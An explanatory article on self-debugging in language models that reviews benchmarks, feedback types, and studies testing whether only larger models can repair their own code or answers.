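# Self-debugging and model size in language models

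## What self-debugging is and where the size claim came from

In self-debugging, also called self-repair, a language model revises its own program after the program fails or someone suspects it will. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Because program code is text, the same model can write a function, take the resulting error message as input, and rewrite the function.

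The claim that only larger models can self-debug goes back to an appendix of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). There is little dispute that the leading models can. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed seven leading models of 2025 through command-line tasks, and in 71% of the successful runs the model had recovered from at least one error. The remaining dispute is about models with roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer, although *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) reports gains even from a model with 8 billion.

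### A repair loop, step by step

HumanEval is a set of Python exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote to measure how well models program. One exercise asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. For the list `[5, 8, 7, 1]` the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from 0, which puts the 5 and the 7 in even positions. Suppose a model's first program is this:

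```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst if x % 2 == 1)
```

The program adds up the odd numbers wherever they stand. A unit test, which is a small check that pairs an input with the output it should produce, exposes the mistake:

```python
assert solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12
```

The function returns 13 because it has also counted the 1 at the end, and Python stops with an `AssertionError`. That message alone shows only that some result did not match the expected one. Many test runners also show the returned value, 13, and the expected value, 12, which gives the model more information.

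What happens next varies between studies. In Arimbur's loop, which is about as plain as they come, the model receives the task description, its own failed program and the error message, along with a request for a corrected function, and it gets up to four such rounds. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, put a step in between. Their model first explains its code in ordinary language and only then revises it, much as some programmers find bugs by explaining their code line by line to a rubber duck. A useful explanation here would be that the function checks whether each number is odd but never checks where it stands. The revision then almost writes itself:

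```python
def solution(lst):
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

The expression `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting from position 0. The second run returns 12, the test passes and the loop ends.

Passing one test is weak evidence that a program is correct, though. A model could also have made the first program pass by ignoring the last element of the list. That version correctly returns 12 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]`, but it also returns 12 for a list of five threes, where the right answer is 9. Researchers therefore score the final program on hidden tests, which the model never sees during repair.

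### Tests, benchmarks and pass@k

HumanEval has 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had been trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-sharing site, where solutions to many existing exercises are public. The problems differ a lot in difficulty. Codex, the team's code-writing model, had a 90% chance of passing on a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance on the odd-numbers exercise, and a 0.5% chance on a function that unscrambles a string.

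The other common benchmark is MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). It has 974 short tasks written by crowdworkers, each with three tests, and 500 of the tasks form the test set. The reference solutions average 6.8 lines. Some task descriptions are ambiguous. One, for example, asks for "the number of squares in a rectangle" without further detail. Austin and colleagues edited and checked 426 of the tasks by hand, and the success rate on 100 problems that appear in both versions rose from 63% on the original to 79% on the edited one. So a fair number of failures on the original MBPP come from the wording or the tests, and better debugging would not reliably fix them. For repair experiments, Chen, Lin and colleagues showed the model the first of the three tests and hid the other two.

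The usual score on both benchmarks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen, Tworek and colleagues generate n programs per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and average this expression over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

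The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. With 10 programs of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The shortcut 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, which is too low. Pass@k depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Repair studies mostly report pass@1 before and after the loop. The difference, in percentage points, is the repair gain. Calling the second number pass@1 is questionable when the loop runs each draft against the tests used for scoring, because the model then gets several tries with access to those tests. Shinn and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work, so their own method does not use the benchmark's tests.

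### What counts as "larger"

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and a "large" model usually means one with many parameters. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to set those numbers. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their models, counts training compute across every stage of training the final model.

Model size and training compute tend to rise together, but compute can increase while size stays fixed. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tracks OLMo-2 models through pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. On a code-reasoning task, the models showed a small but growing tendency to correct themselves as pre-training continued. More training does not add parameters to a model, so this kind of change comes from more compute and data at a fixed size.

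Nobody outside the company can check the size or training compute of some of the best-known models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, discloses neither. A claim about what "larger models" can do that uses GPT-4 as the example therefore relies on an assumption about GPT-4's size.

### Reflexion and its appendix

Reflexion lets a model learn from failed attempts without changing its parameters. For programming tasks, the model first writes its own unit tests. The software throws out any that are not valid Python and keeps at most six. The model then writes a program, and the software runs it on these tests. If a test fails, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and that note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop stops when the program passes all the self-written tests or the attempts run out. The benchmark's hidden tests determine the score only after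 the loop ends.

With GPT-4, this raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 80% to 91% but lowered it on MBPP from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the drop to the tests GPT-4 wrote for itself. Of the programs that passed all of these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed the tests were correct, so the loop often sent working code back for repair.

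The claim about size is one sentence in Appendix A, where Shinn and colleagues call the ability to specify self-corrections "an emergent quality of stronger, larger models". An emergent ability is, roughly, one that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable from the smaller ones. Critics dispute both this definition and its application to language models. The claim is based on two sets of results.

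The first concerns StarChat-beta, a coding assistant with 16 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β*. Averaged over eight trials, it scored 0.26 on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion. The standard deviations across trials were less than one problem out of 164, so this is good evidence that Reflexion did not help this model in this set-up.

The second set covers three OpenAI models on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model received the relevant text in one version and had to search for it in the other. The last column below is the gain divided by the share of questions the model got wrong at first.

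| Model | Version | Before | After | Gain (points) | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | text supplied | 60% | 77% | 17 | 43% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text supplied | 57% | 71% | 14 | 33% |
| gpt-4 | text supplied | 68% | 80% | 12 | 38% |
| text-davinci-003 | search | 30% | 55% | 25 | 36% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | search | 26% | 38% | 12 | 16% |
| gpt-4 | search | 39% | 51% | 12 | 20% |

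All three models improved, which fits the claim, but the gains did not grow with model strength. GPT-4 had the best starting score in both versions but never the largest gain. The last column adjusts for GPT-4 having less room to improve, and text-davinci-003 still scores higher than GPT-4 there.

There is a bigger problem with setting these results beside StarChat-beta's. The two groups did different tasks and got different feedback. After each HotPotQA attempt, the software compared the answer with the correct one and passed on whether it matched. The models therefore knew for certain when to try again, and they never had occasion to spoil a right answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, went back to the same 100 questions, without supplying any text, to see how much this signal was worth. With it, GPT-4 went from 49% to 59%.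 Without it, GPT-4 stood at 49% after one round of self-correction and at 43% after two. (Huang and colleagues considered 100 questions too few for meaningful statistics and left HotPotQA out of their further analysis, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

StarChat-beta had no such signal. It had to rely on tests it wrote itself, and a model that solves about a quarter of HumanEval on the first try probably writes many wrong tests too. If a wrong program passes, the loop stops too early, and if a correct one fails, the model is prompted to change it. Shinn and colleagues measured how often this happened with GPT-4 but give no figures for StarChat-beta. With decent tests, StarChat-beta might have been able to repair programs well.

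GPT-4's results make this plausible. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 scored 60% on its own and 68% with the full method. When Shinn and colleagues removed the self-written tests, it scored 52%. When they kept the tests but removed the written note on what went wrong, it scored 60%, which is no gain, as with StarChat-beta. These differences are only four problems each, but they suggest that a missing or faulty part of the loop can eliminate the gain for a strong model.

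The claim has some support from one comparison on equal terms, in which the same method raised GPT-4's HumanEval score by 11 points and did not improve StarChat-beta's. But this comparison covers only two models, one of unknown size, on one benchmark. Without a series of models in between, it can't show at what size the ability appears or whether it appears abruptly. The claim is also about *specifying* corrections, the step where the model states what went wrong, while the experiment recorded only whether the final programs passed.

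### Three explanations for the flat result

The simplest reading is that there is a real threshold in parameter count, below which a model cannot diagnose its own errors, whatever feedback it gets. If so, models that share their data and training method but differ in size should show almost no gain from repair up to some size and a clear gain above it.

The flat line may also be an artefact of scoring. Pass@1 counts only programs that pass every test, so it doesn't rise when a program goes from passing two of seven tests to passing six. Fixes and new errors can also cancel out. If StarChat-beta fixed five programs in a trial and broke five others, its score would still be 0.26, and the average over eight trials would be the same as if the model had changed nothing.

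The third is training. StarChat-beta was trained on a collection of dialogues to follow requests, and Hugging Face notes that it did not go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour. GPT-4 did go through that stage. *Self-Refine* (2023) tested a similar loop of feedback and revision on a range of tasks and found that Vicuna-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, could write first drafts but struggled to revise them. Even with correct feedback in the prompt, it often repeated its earlier output or made up a conversation. *Self-Refine* suggests that Vicuna coped badly with prompts that teach a task by example because it had trained on conversations. That explanation does not involve size, and it could also apply to StarChat-beta.

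Training can make a large difference to how well a model of a given size programs. On HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that a 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved almost no problems on the first attempt, while Codex, with the same number of parameters and further training on code, solved 28.8%. In *When Requirements Interact* (2026), two coding models edited their code and retested it after about 77% of failed tests. After additional training on long programming tasks, they did so after 86% and 87% of failed tests. Those percentages count all attempts at repair, whether or not they succeeded.

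## Repair with test results and repair without them

An evaluator first decides what the model sees after its program fails. In Reflexion's experiments, StarChat-beta had only the tests it wrote itself, while the HotPotQA models had a reliable signal of right or wrong. A lack of improvement with one kind of feedback is weak evidence about another, so evaluators need to test the claim about model size separately for each.

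### Kinds of feedback

The table below uses the odd-numbers program from the previous section, which returned 13 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]` instead of the correct 12.

| Feedback | What the model gets besides the task and its program |
|---|---|
| None | A request to check the program |
| Verdict | "The program is wrong" |
| Error message and failed case | The input, the expected 12 and the returned 13 |
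| Self-written tests | The same details, but the expected value is the model's own guess |
| Execution trace | The values during the run: the total goes from 5 to 12 to 13 |

Revision with no outside signal is called intrinsic self-correction. The model then has to work out for itself whether anything is wrong.

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, put most of this ordering into mathematics. Let L be the faulty line, τ the full trace of a run on a failing test, y the value the program returns, and b the verdict. For a given program and test, L determines τ, τ determines y, and y determines b. Information about L can get lost at each step, and none can appear, so

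$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau)$$

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which an observation reduces uncertainty about L. Finding the fault among 32 equally suspicious lines takes 5 bits, while a verdict provides at most 1 and often far less in practice. If exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is correct, finding it takes about 10 bits, but learning that one edit failed provides only about 0.0014. A model that sees only verdicts therefore has to rely mostly on what it already knows about likely bugs. This is a reason to expect strong models to have their biggest advantage when feedback is poor.

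With a trace, the model also doesn't have to simulate the program itself. A model that simulates each step correctly 98% of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

The inequality limits what feedback contains, though, and a model may not be able to use all of it. Adnan and Kuhn took 1,014 cases in which one of four Qwen2.5 models had failed a task from BigCodeBench, a Python benchmark, despite five rounds of ordinary repair. With a trace of the first failing test, the models solved 299 of them. With traces of every failing test, they solved 261. (The 299 comes from the results table and makes 29.5%, while the abstract gives 26.7%.)

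Tests that the model writes itself are hard to place in this ordering. Running one shows the model what its code returns, which is new information, but the expected value is the model's own guess and may be wrong.

### The 2023 experiments with and without tests

Chen, Lin and colleagues put worked examples of their explain-and-revise method in the prompt and did no extra training. They allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer. They tested Codex (in a later version called code-davinci-002), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder. StarCoder, an open model from the same family as StarChat-beta, has 15.5 billion parameters. They don't give the sizes of the other models.

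The experiments used three tasks. On MBPP, the model received one of the three tests for each problem. On TransCoder, it translated 560 C++ functions into Python and received all ten tests for each. On Spider, it turned questions into SQL database queries. With no tests, it had to judge whether each query was right from the first rows of the table the query returned. The scores below are percentages.

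| Task and feedback | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, first try | 61.4 | 67.6 | 72.8 | 47.2 |
| Verdict from the test | 68.2 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 50.6 |
| Test details | 69.4 | 72.2 | 80.6 | 52.2 |
| Test details and explanation | 69.8 | 74.2 | 80.4 | 52.2 |
| Test details and imagined trace | 70.8 | 72.8 | 80.2 | 53.2 |
| TransCoder, first try | 80.4 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 70.0 |
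| Verdict from the tests | 89.3 | 91.6 | 80.9 | 72.9 |
| Test details | 91.6 | 92.7 | 88.8 | 76.4 |
| Test details and explanation | 92.5 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 76.6 |
| Test details and imagined trace | 87.9 | 92.3 | 89.5 | 73.6 |
| Spider, first try | 81.3 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| The model's own verdict | 81.3 | 72.2 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Own verdict and explanation | 84.1 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The "imagined trace" is the model's own line-by-line account of what the program would do. Unlike the traces in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, it contains no output from running the program.

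With test results, StarCoder's best score was 6.0 points above its first try on MBPP and 6.6 points above it on TransCoder. GPT-3.5 gained at most 6.6 and 3.6 points, and GPT-4 gained at most 7.8 and 13.1. StarCoder's MBPP result is more convincing because two of the three tests stayed hidden from it, whereas TransCoder used the same tests for feedback and scoring. StarCoder also had more failing programs to start with, so it had more room to improve.

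A verdict of right or wrong alone was enough for 3.4 points of StarCoder's 6.0-point gain on MBPP. Such a verdict contains little information about the fault, but it identifies which programs need another try, and some of those need only a small change. On MBPP, more than 10% of the initial programs could be fixed by reordering the function's arguments or matching their types.

Without tests, StarCoder gained 0.2 points on Spider, Codex gained 2.8 and GPT-4 gained only 0.4. A size threshold alone can't explain these results if GPT-4 is larger than Codex, as almost everyone believes. Chen, Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training had prepared it to follow instructions without examples, so it made less use of the worked examples in the prompt.

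When test execution was also turned off on the other two tasks, the best gains on MBPP were 4.8 points for Codex, 3.6 for GPT-4 and 1.6 for GPT-3.5. On TransCoder, they were 3.5, 1.1 and zero, respectively. This experiment did not include StarCoder, so it doesn't show whether StarCoder failed on Spider because it had no tests or because it was bad at SQL.

### Tests that the model writes itself

Real programming tasks often come without tests, so an obvious fix is to have the model write some. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They had each model write a program and ten tests from the task description, then compared two ways of using the tests.

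A language model can repair its program with or without test results. With test results, the model is told that the program failed if its output differs from the expected output, and may also be given the details of the failed test. Without them, software runs the program on the test's input and records the variables before and after each block of code. The model then uses these runtime states, but not the expected output, to judge whether the program is correct.

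The table gives the average score over HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add more tests to HumanEval and MBPP, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The last three columns show the change in percentage points after one round of repair.

| Model | First try | Verdict only | Verdict and details | Runtime states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | +1.0 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | −0.1 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
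| Llama-3-70B | 58.4% | −4.6 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.7% | −2.0 | −3.8 | +0.6 |

All four models repaired code better with runtime states than with test verdicts, although the gains were small and came from single deterministic runs. The ranking didn't follow model size, since Qwen, with 7 billion parameters, did better than Llama, with 70 billion, in every column. Training is a likely reason, as Qwen is a specialist coding model.

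More detail made results worse for every model, whereas it had helped StarCoder when the tests were correct. The difference arose because the models' own tests were often wrong. On HumanEval, about 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, and about 85% of Qwen's. But a single wrong test can send a working program back for repair, and only 59% of GPT-4o's sets of tests were entirely correct, and 45% of Qwen's.

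One example shows how this misleads a model. The task is to rotate the digits of a number, or to reverse them if the requested shift is larger than the number of digits. For 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returned "54321", but the expected output in the self-written test was "51234". The model has to recognise that the test is wrong and leave the code alone, even though the feedback presents the test as correct. If it trusts the feedback, it breaks the program by trying to produce "51234". Runtime states don't include a wrong expected output like this one.

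Such false alarms were common. According to the preprint of the same study, 46.3% of Qwen's HumanEval programs were correct but failed the model's own tests, compared with 33.5% of GPT-4o's. A weaker model can therefore look worse at repair partly because it is worse at writing tests. This supports the suspicion that StarChat-beta's tests contributed to its lack of improvement in *Reflexion*.

On harder problems the verdicts are more often right because more of the programs are wrong. On the medium problems in LiveCodeBench, 75% of Qwen's programs were wrong and failed its tests, and 21% were correct but failed them. For GPT-4o the figures were 65% and 28%. The verdict alone raised GPT-4o's score by 8.0 points and Qwen's by 0.6. Bad tests can't explain that gap, since Qwen's failing verdicts were more reliable than GPT-4o's on these problems. The two models may differ in their ability to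 repair programs, but Claude gained only 1.1 points and Llama lost 1.2, so GPT-4o looks more like an exception than part of a trend in which larger models gain more.

### Revision with no outside signal

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" in 2023, and their negative result shaped the later debate. Their main tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again.

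When the software used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and GPT-4 from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the correct answers, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5 to 74.7% and GPT-4 to 89.0%. Llama-2, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. The failure therefore wasn't limited to small models, since the largest models of the time also got worse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept most of its GSM8K answers, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

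On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when the software signaled it to stop at a correct answer. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model can make this gain by trying other options until the software accepts one. Without the signal, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

Part of this collapse came from the prompts. After one round, Llama-2 scored 43.5% on GSM8K when prompted to "report any serious problems you find" and 58.0% when prompted to verify the answer and explain, which was still below its starting score. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that neutral prompts and deterministic output remove the harm. They are probably right about the harm, but the benefit they found was small. At best, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.49% on CommonSenseQA.

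Newer models can sometimes improve their answers by revising them, but revision is still unreliable. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models on reading, maths and causal reasoning, in 82 combinations of model and task. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of them. The biggest gain on maths was for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. But 17.4% is suspiciously low for a model of that generation, so the second prompt may have drawn out answers that the first one failed to. Even in this case, revision made 19% of the correct answers wrong. On the reading task, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%.

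Some evidence even hints at a reversed size effect. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were harder to fix. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) attributes the small benefit of revision to the lack of new information, which makes a second pass behave like generating the answer again. None of these later studies tested code, where a model can at least compare its program with the task line by line.

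### Planted errors in reasoning

A model may fail to correct itself because it can't recognise an error or because its own errors are unusually hard to see. Planting an error in its work helps to separate these causes. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested seven models of 7 to 671 billion parameters this way. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (word pieces) of a solution to a maths problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then inserted an error, for instance by changing 1.5 to 15. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, with no prompt to check anything.

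Their headline result is that accuracy fell from each model's normal level by an average of 78.1 percentage points for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7 points for larger ones, excluding the 671-billion-parameter R1. The two averages seem to come from different tests. The accuracies they report give a 78.1-point drop for the smaller models on GSM8K, where the larger ones fell by 45.1 points. The 41.7-point drop matches the larger models' results on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K.

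| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, with error | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
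| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

On GSM8K, the smaller models lost considerably more accuracy than the larger ones, which is some of the better evidence that size matters when models get no outside feedback. The gap was narrower on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, partly because the smaller models had less accuracy to lose. They lost 34.8 points there, and the larger models lost 25.9.

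Larger models also didn't consistently do better within the groups. Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, recovered hardly more often on GSM8K than Command R7B. QwQ, with 32 billion, did much better than the two models of about 70 billion. QwQ and R1 are reasoning models, which write out long solutions and check them along the way. When QwQ had to continue a solution that another model had begun, its GSM8K score fell to 24.0%, so its advantage depended heavily on starting in its own style. Silver and colleagues say a firm conclusion about scale would require comparing sizes within one model family, which they didn't do.

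Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error in either the user's message or the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. The gap appeared across model sizes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. These models could correct the error but didn't, so a small model's failure to improve its answers without feedback is poor evidence that it lacks the ability to correct them.

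However, planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui presented real model errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A decimal-place error is also a poor substitute for a misunderstood task, which is a common cause of wrong programs.

### How far the threshold moves

With correct test results, the apparent threshold drops below 7 billion parameters, at least for recent coding models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did worse when it used the results of its own tests, but improved when Chen, Tao and colleagues supplied correct ones. Arimbur also found gains at 8 billion parameters with prompting alone. These models are newer than StarCoder and StarChat-beta, so better training accounts for some of the drop. But Qwen's change from loss to gain must come from the tests, because the model was the same in both cases.

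Adnan and Kuhn's experiment shows the same thing across a series of model sizes. With one trace, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 29% of the BigCodeBench tasks that its ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 27% of the tasks its own loop had failed to solve. Each rerun began with a new program, and a single new program solves about 11% of these tasks for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one, so repair accounts for closer to 18% and 20%. These results show that a 7-billion-parameter model can use such feedback, but not that the two models are equally good at debugging, because the larger model's remaining tasks were harder.

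Adding traces to the feedback brought almost no overall gain on LiveCodeBench, where a wrong program more often reflects a wrong idea than a slip. This was true even for the tests the models could see. With one trace, the four models together passed those tests on 28.5% of the remaining problems, compared with 27.8% under ordinary repair. The share rose from 12.4% to 18.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 33.0% to 38.5% for the 32-billion one, but it fell slightly for the 14-billion model and from 38.4% to 29.3% for the 72-billion one, so the benefit didn't grow with size.

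With self-written tests, the size threshold depends on how good the tests are and how the loop uses them. Qwen at 7 billion parameters lost 2.0 points with verdicts and gained 0.6 with runtime states, while Llama at 70 billion lost points with both. With no outside signal, there is no clear size threshold. GPT-4 lost accuracy in 2023, and in 2026 models above and below 10 billion parameters gained on some tasks and lost on others.

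It is less certain how small a model can be and still use correct test results. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which compares feedback with a placebo in small code models, notes that most evidence that feedback helps comes from stronger or specially trained models. It adds that difficulty using feedback seems greatest below a few billion parameters.

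## How the choice of score changes the size effect

Two models given the same feedback can look equally good at debugging by one score and very unequal by another. In Arimbur's experiments on HumanEval, repair raised the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, by 9.8 percentage points and that of Llama 3.3 70B by 10.4. Size makes almost no difference to that score, but the smaller model fixed 30% of its failing programs and the larger one fixed 61%.

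### Repair gain, repair rate and breakage rate

The 9.8 and 10.4 points are repair gains. The two percentages are repair rates, which measure the share of initially failing programs that end up correct. A third score, the breakage rate, is the share of initially correct programs that revision makes wrong.

One formula connects all three. Let p be the first-try pass rate, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate, each written as a fraction. After revision, the correct programs are those that started correct and stayed that way, p(1 − b), plus those that started wrong and got fixed, (1 − p)r. Subtracting the first-try pass rate leaves the gain:

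$$\text{gain} = p(1-b) + (1-p)r - p = (1-p)r - pb$$

Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct at first. If the model fixes half of the 40 failures and breaks a tenth of the 60 correct programs, it fixes 20 and breaks 6, so accuracy rises by 14 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved the same relation in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, using the share of correct answers that stay correct after revision instead of the share that break.

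The gain from self-debugging depends on how often the model succeeds on the first try as well as on how well it revises. A model that gets 90% right on the first try must repair every failure to gain 10 points, while a model that starts at 50% needs to repair only one failure in five.

The breakage rate is zero when the tests are valid and the loop stops as soon as a program passes them, because the model never gets to change a correct program. This is true even when the model sees only some of the tests. Hiding tests does lower the repair rate, because the loop also stops on a wrong program that passes the visible tests. The model can break correct programs when the tests are wrong, as many self-written tests are, or when there are no tests and the model reviews every program.

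### Arimbur's seven models

Besides the two Llama models above, Arimbur tested Qwen3 32B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and two Gemini 2.5 models. The two Llama 4 models each use 17 billion parameters at a time out of a larger total. Google does not disclose the sizes of the Gemini models. Each model could write a first program and up to four repairs for each of the 164 HumanEval problems and 257 problems from the hand-checked version of MBPP. Arimbur used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so each round produced a single program.

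The table gives the first-try pass rate, the gain in percentage points and the number of failures repaired. The MBPP counts follow from the percentages Arimbur reports.

| Model | HumanEval, first try | Gain | Repaired | MBPP, first try | Gain | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% | 9.8 | 16 of 54 (30%) | 55.6% | 16.0 | 41 of 114 (36%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 10.4 | 17 of 28 (61%) | 67.7% | 23.0 | 59 of 83 (71%) |
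| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% | 14.0 | 23 of 40 (57%) | 65.4% | 17.9 | 46 of 89 (52%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2% | 6.7 | 11 of 21 (52%) | 72.0% | 20.6 | 53 of 72 (74%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8% | 4.9 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 70.8% | 17.5 | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6% | 9.8 | 16 of 22 (73%) | 63.8% | 30.0 | 77 of 93 (83%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 17.1 | 28 of 44 (64%) | 66.5% | 25.7 | 66 of 86 (77%) |

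Arimbur's loop never touches a passing program, so b is zero and the gain is just (1 − p)r. For the two Llama 3 models on HumanEval, that gives

$$\text{8B: } \frac{54}{164}\times\frac{16}{54} = 9.8\% \qquad \text{70B: } \frac{28}{164}\times\frac{17}{28} = 10.4\%$$

The 8-billion model had almost twice as many failures but repaired about half as large a share of them, so the two models repaired about the same number of programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash repaired 16 programs, as many as Llama 3.1 8B, but it had only 22 to repair.

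On MBPP, the larger Llama 3 model did better on both scores. It gained 23.0 points and repaired 71% of its failures, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 16.0 points and repaired 36%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest repair rate of the seven models on both benchmarks, although its HumanEval gain was larger than Maverick's or Qwen3's.

The HumanEval repair rates aren't very stable. Greedy decoding should produce the same program every time, but the online service that ran the Llama models returned somewhat different first attempts on different occasions. After two rounds of repair in the main experiment, the 8-billion model had fixed 14 of 54 failures (26%) and the 70-billion model 13 of 28 (46%). When Arimbur ran the same prompt again for two rounds, the gap was much smaller, with the models fixing 16 of 56 (29%) and 11 of 31 (35%). The MBPP results come from a single run, but they cover more failures and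 show a far wider gap, so they are better evidence that the larger Llama repairs a larger share of its failures.

All of these repairs are also somewhat easier than they look, because the same tests supplied the feedback and determined the score. An error message can include the failed check, with its input and expected output, and a model can satisfy that check with a special case instead of a general fix. MBPP has only three tests per problem, so four rounds of repair can be enough to reveal all of them. Some MBPP descriptions are ambiguous, and the error message may reveal what the task was, which probably contributes to the larger gains on MBPP. Without hidden tests, we can't tell how many of the repaired programs are correct in general, or whether the larger models benefited more from seeing the tests.

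### Scores when revision can break programs

Without test feedback, ranking two models by gain can even give the opposite order from ranking them by either of the rates used to calculate it. Yang and colleagues had models solve HumanEval problems and then asked them the same questions again, taking ten samples per problem for the models below.

| Model | First try | After revision | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
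|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.1% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.8% | 69.9% | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 14.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 81.3% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 39.7% | 39.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.4% | 32.1% | 6.8% | 15.2% |

Llama 3 70B repaired a larger share of its failures than Llama 3 8B and broke a smaller share of its correct programs. Its score still fell more, by 4.9 points against 2.6, because it had fewer failed programs to fix and more correct ones to break. By the formula, the 8B model gains 9.2 points from repairs and loses 11.8 to breakage, while the 70B model gains 6.5 and loses 11.4. If the 70B model had started from the 8B model's first-try score and kept its own repair and breakage rates, it would have gained about 4 points.

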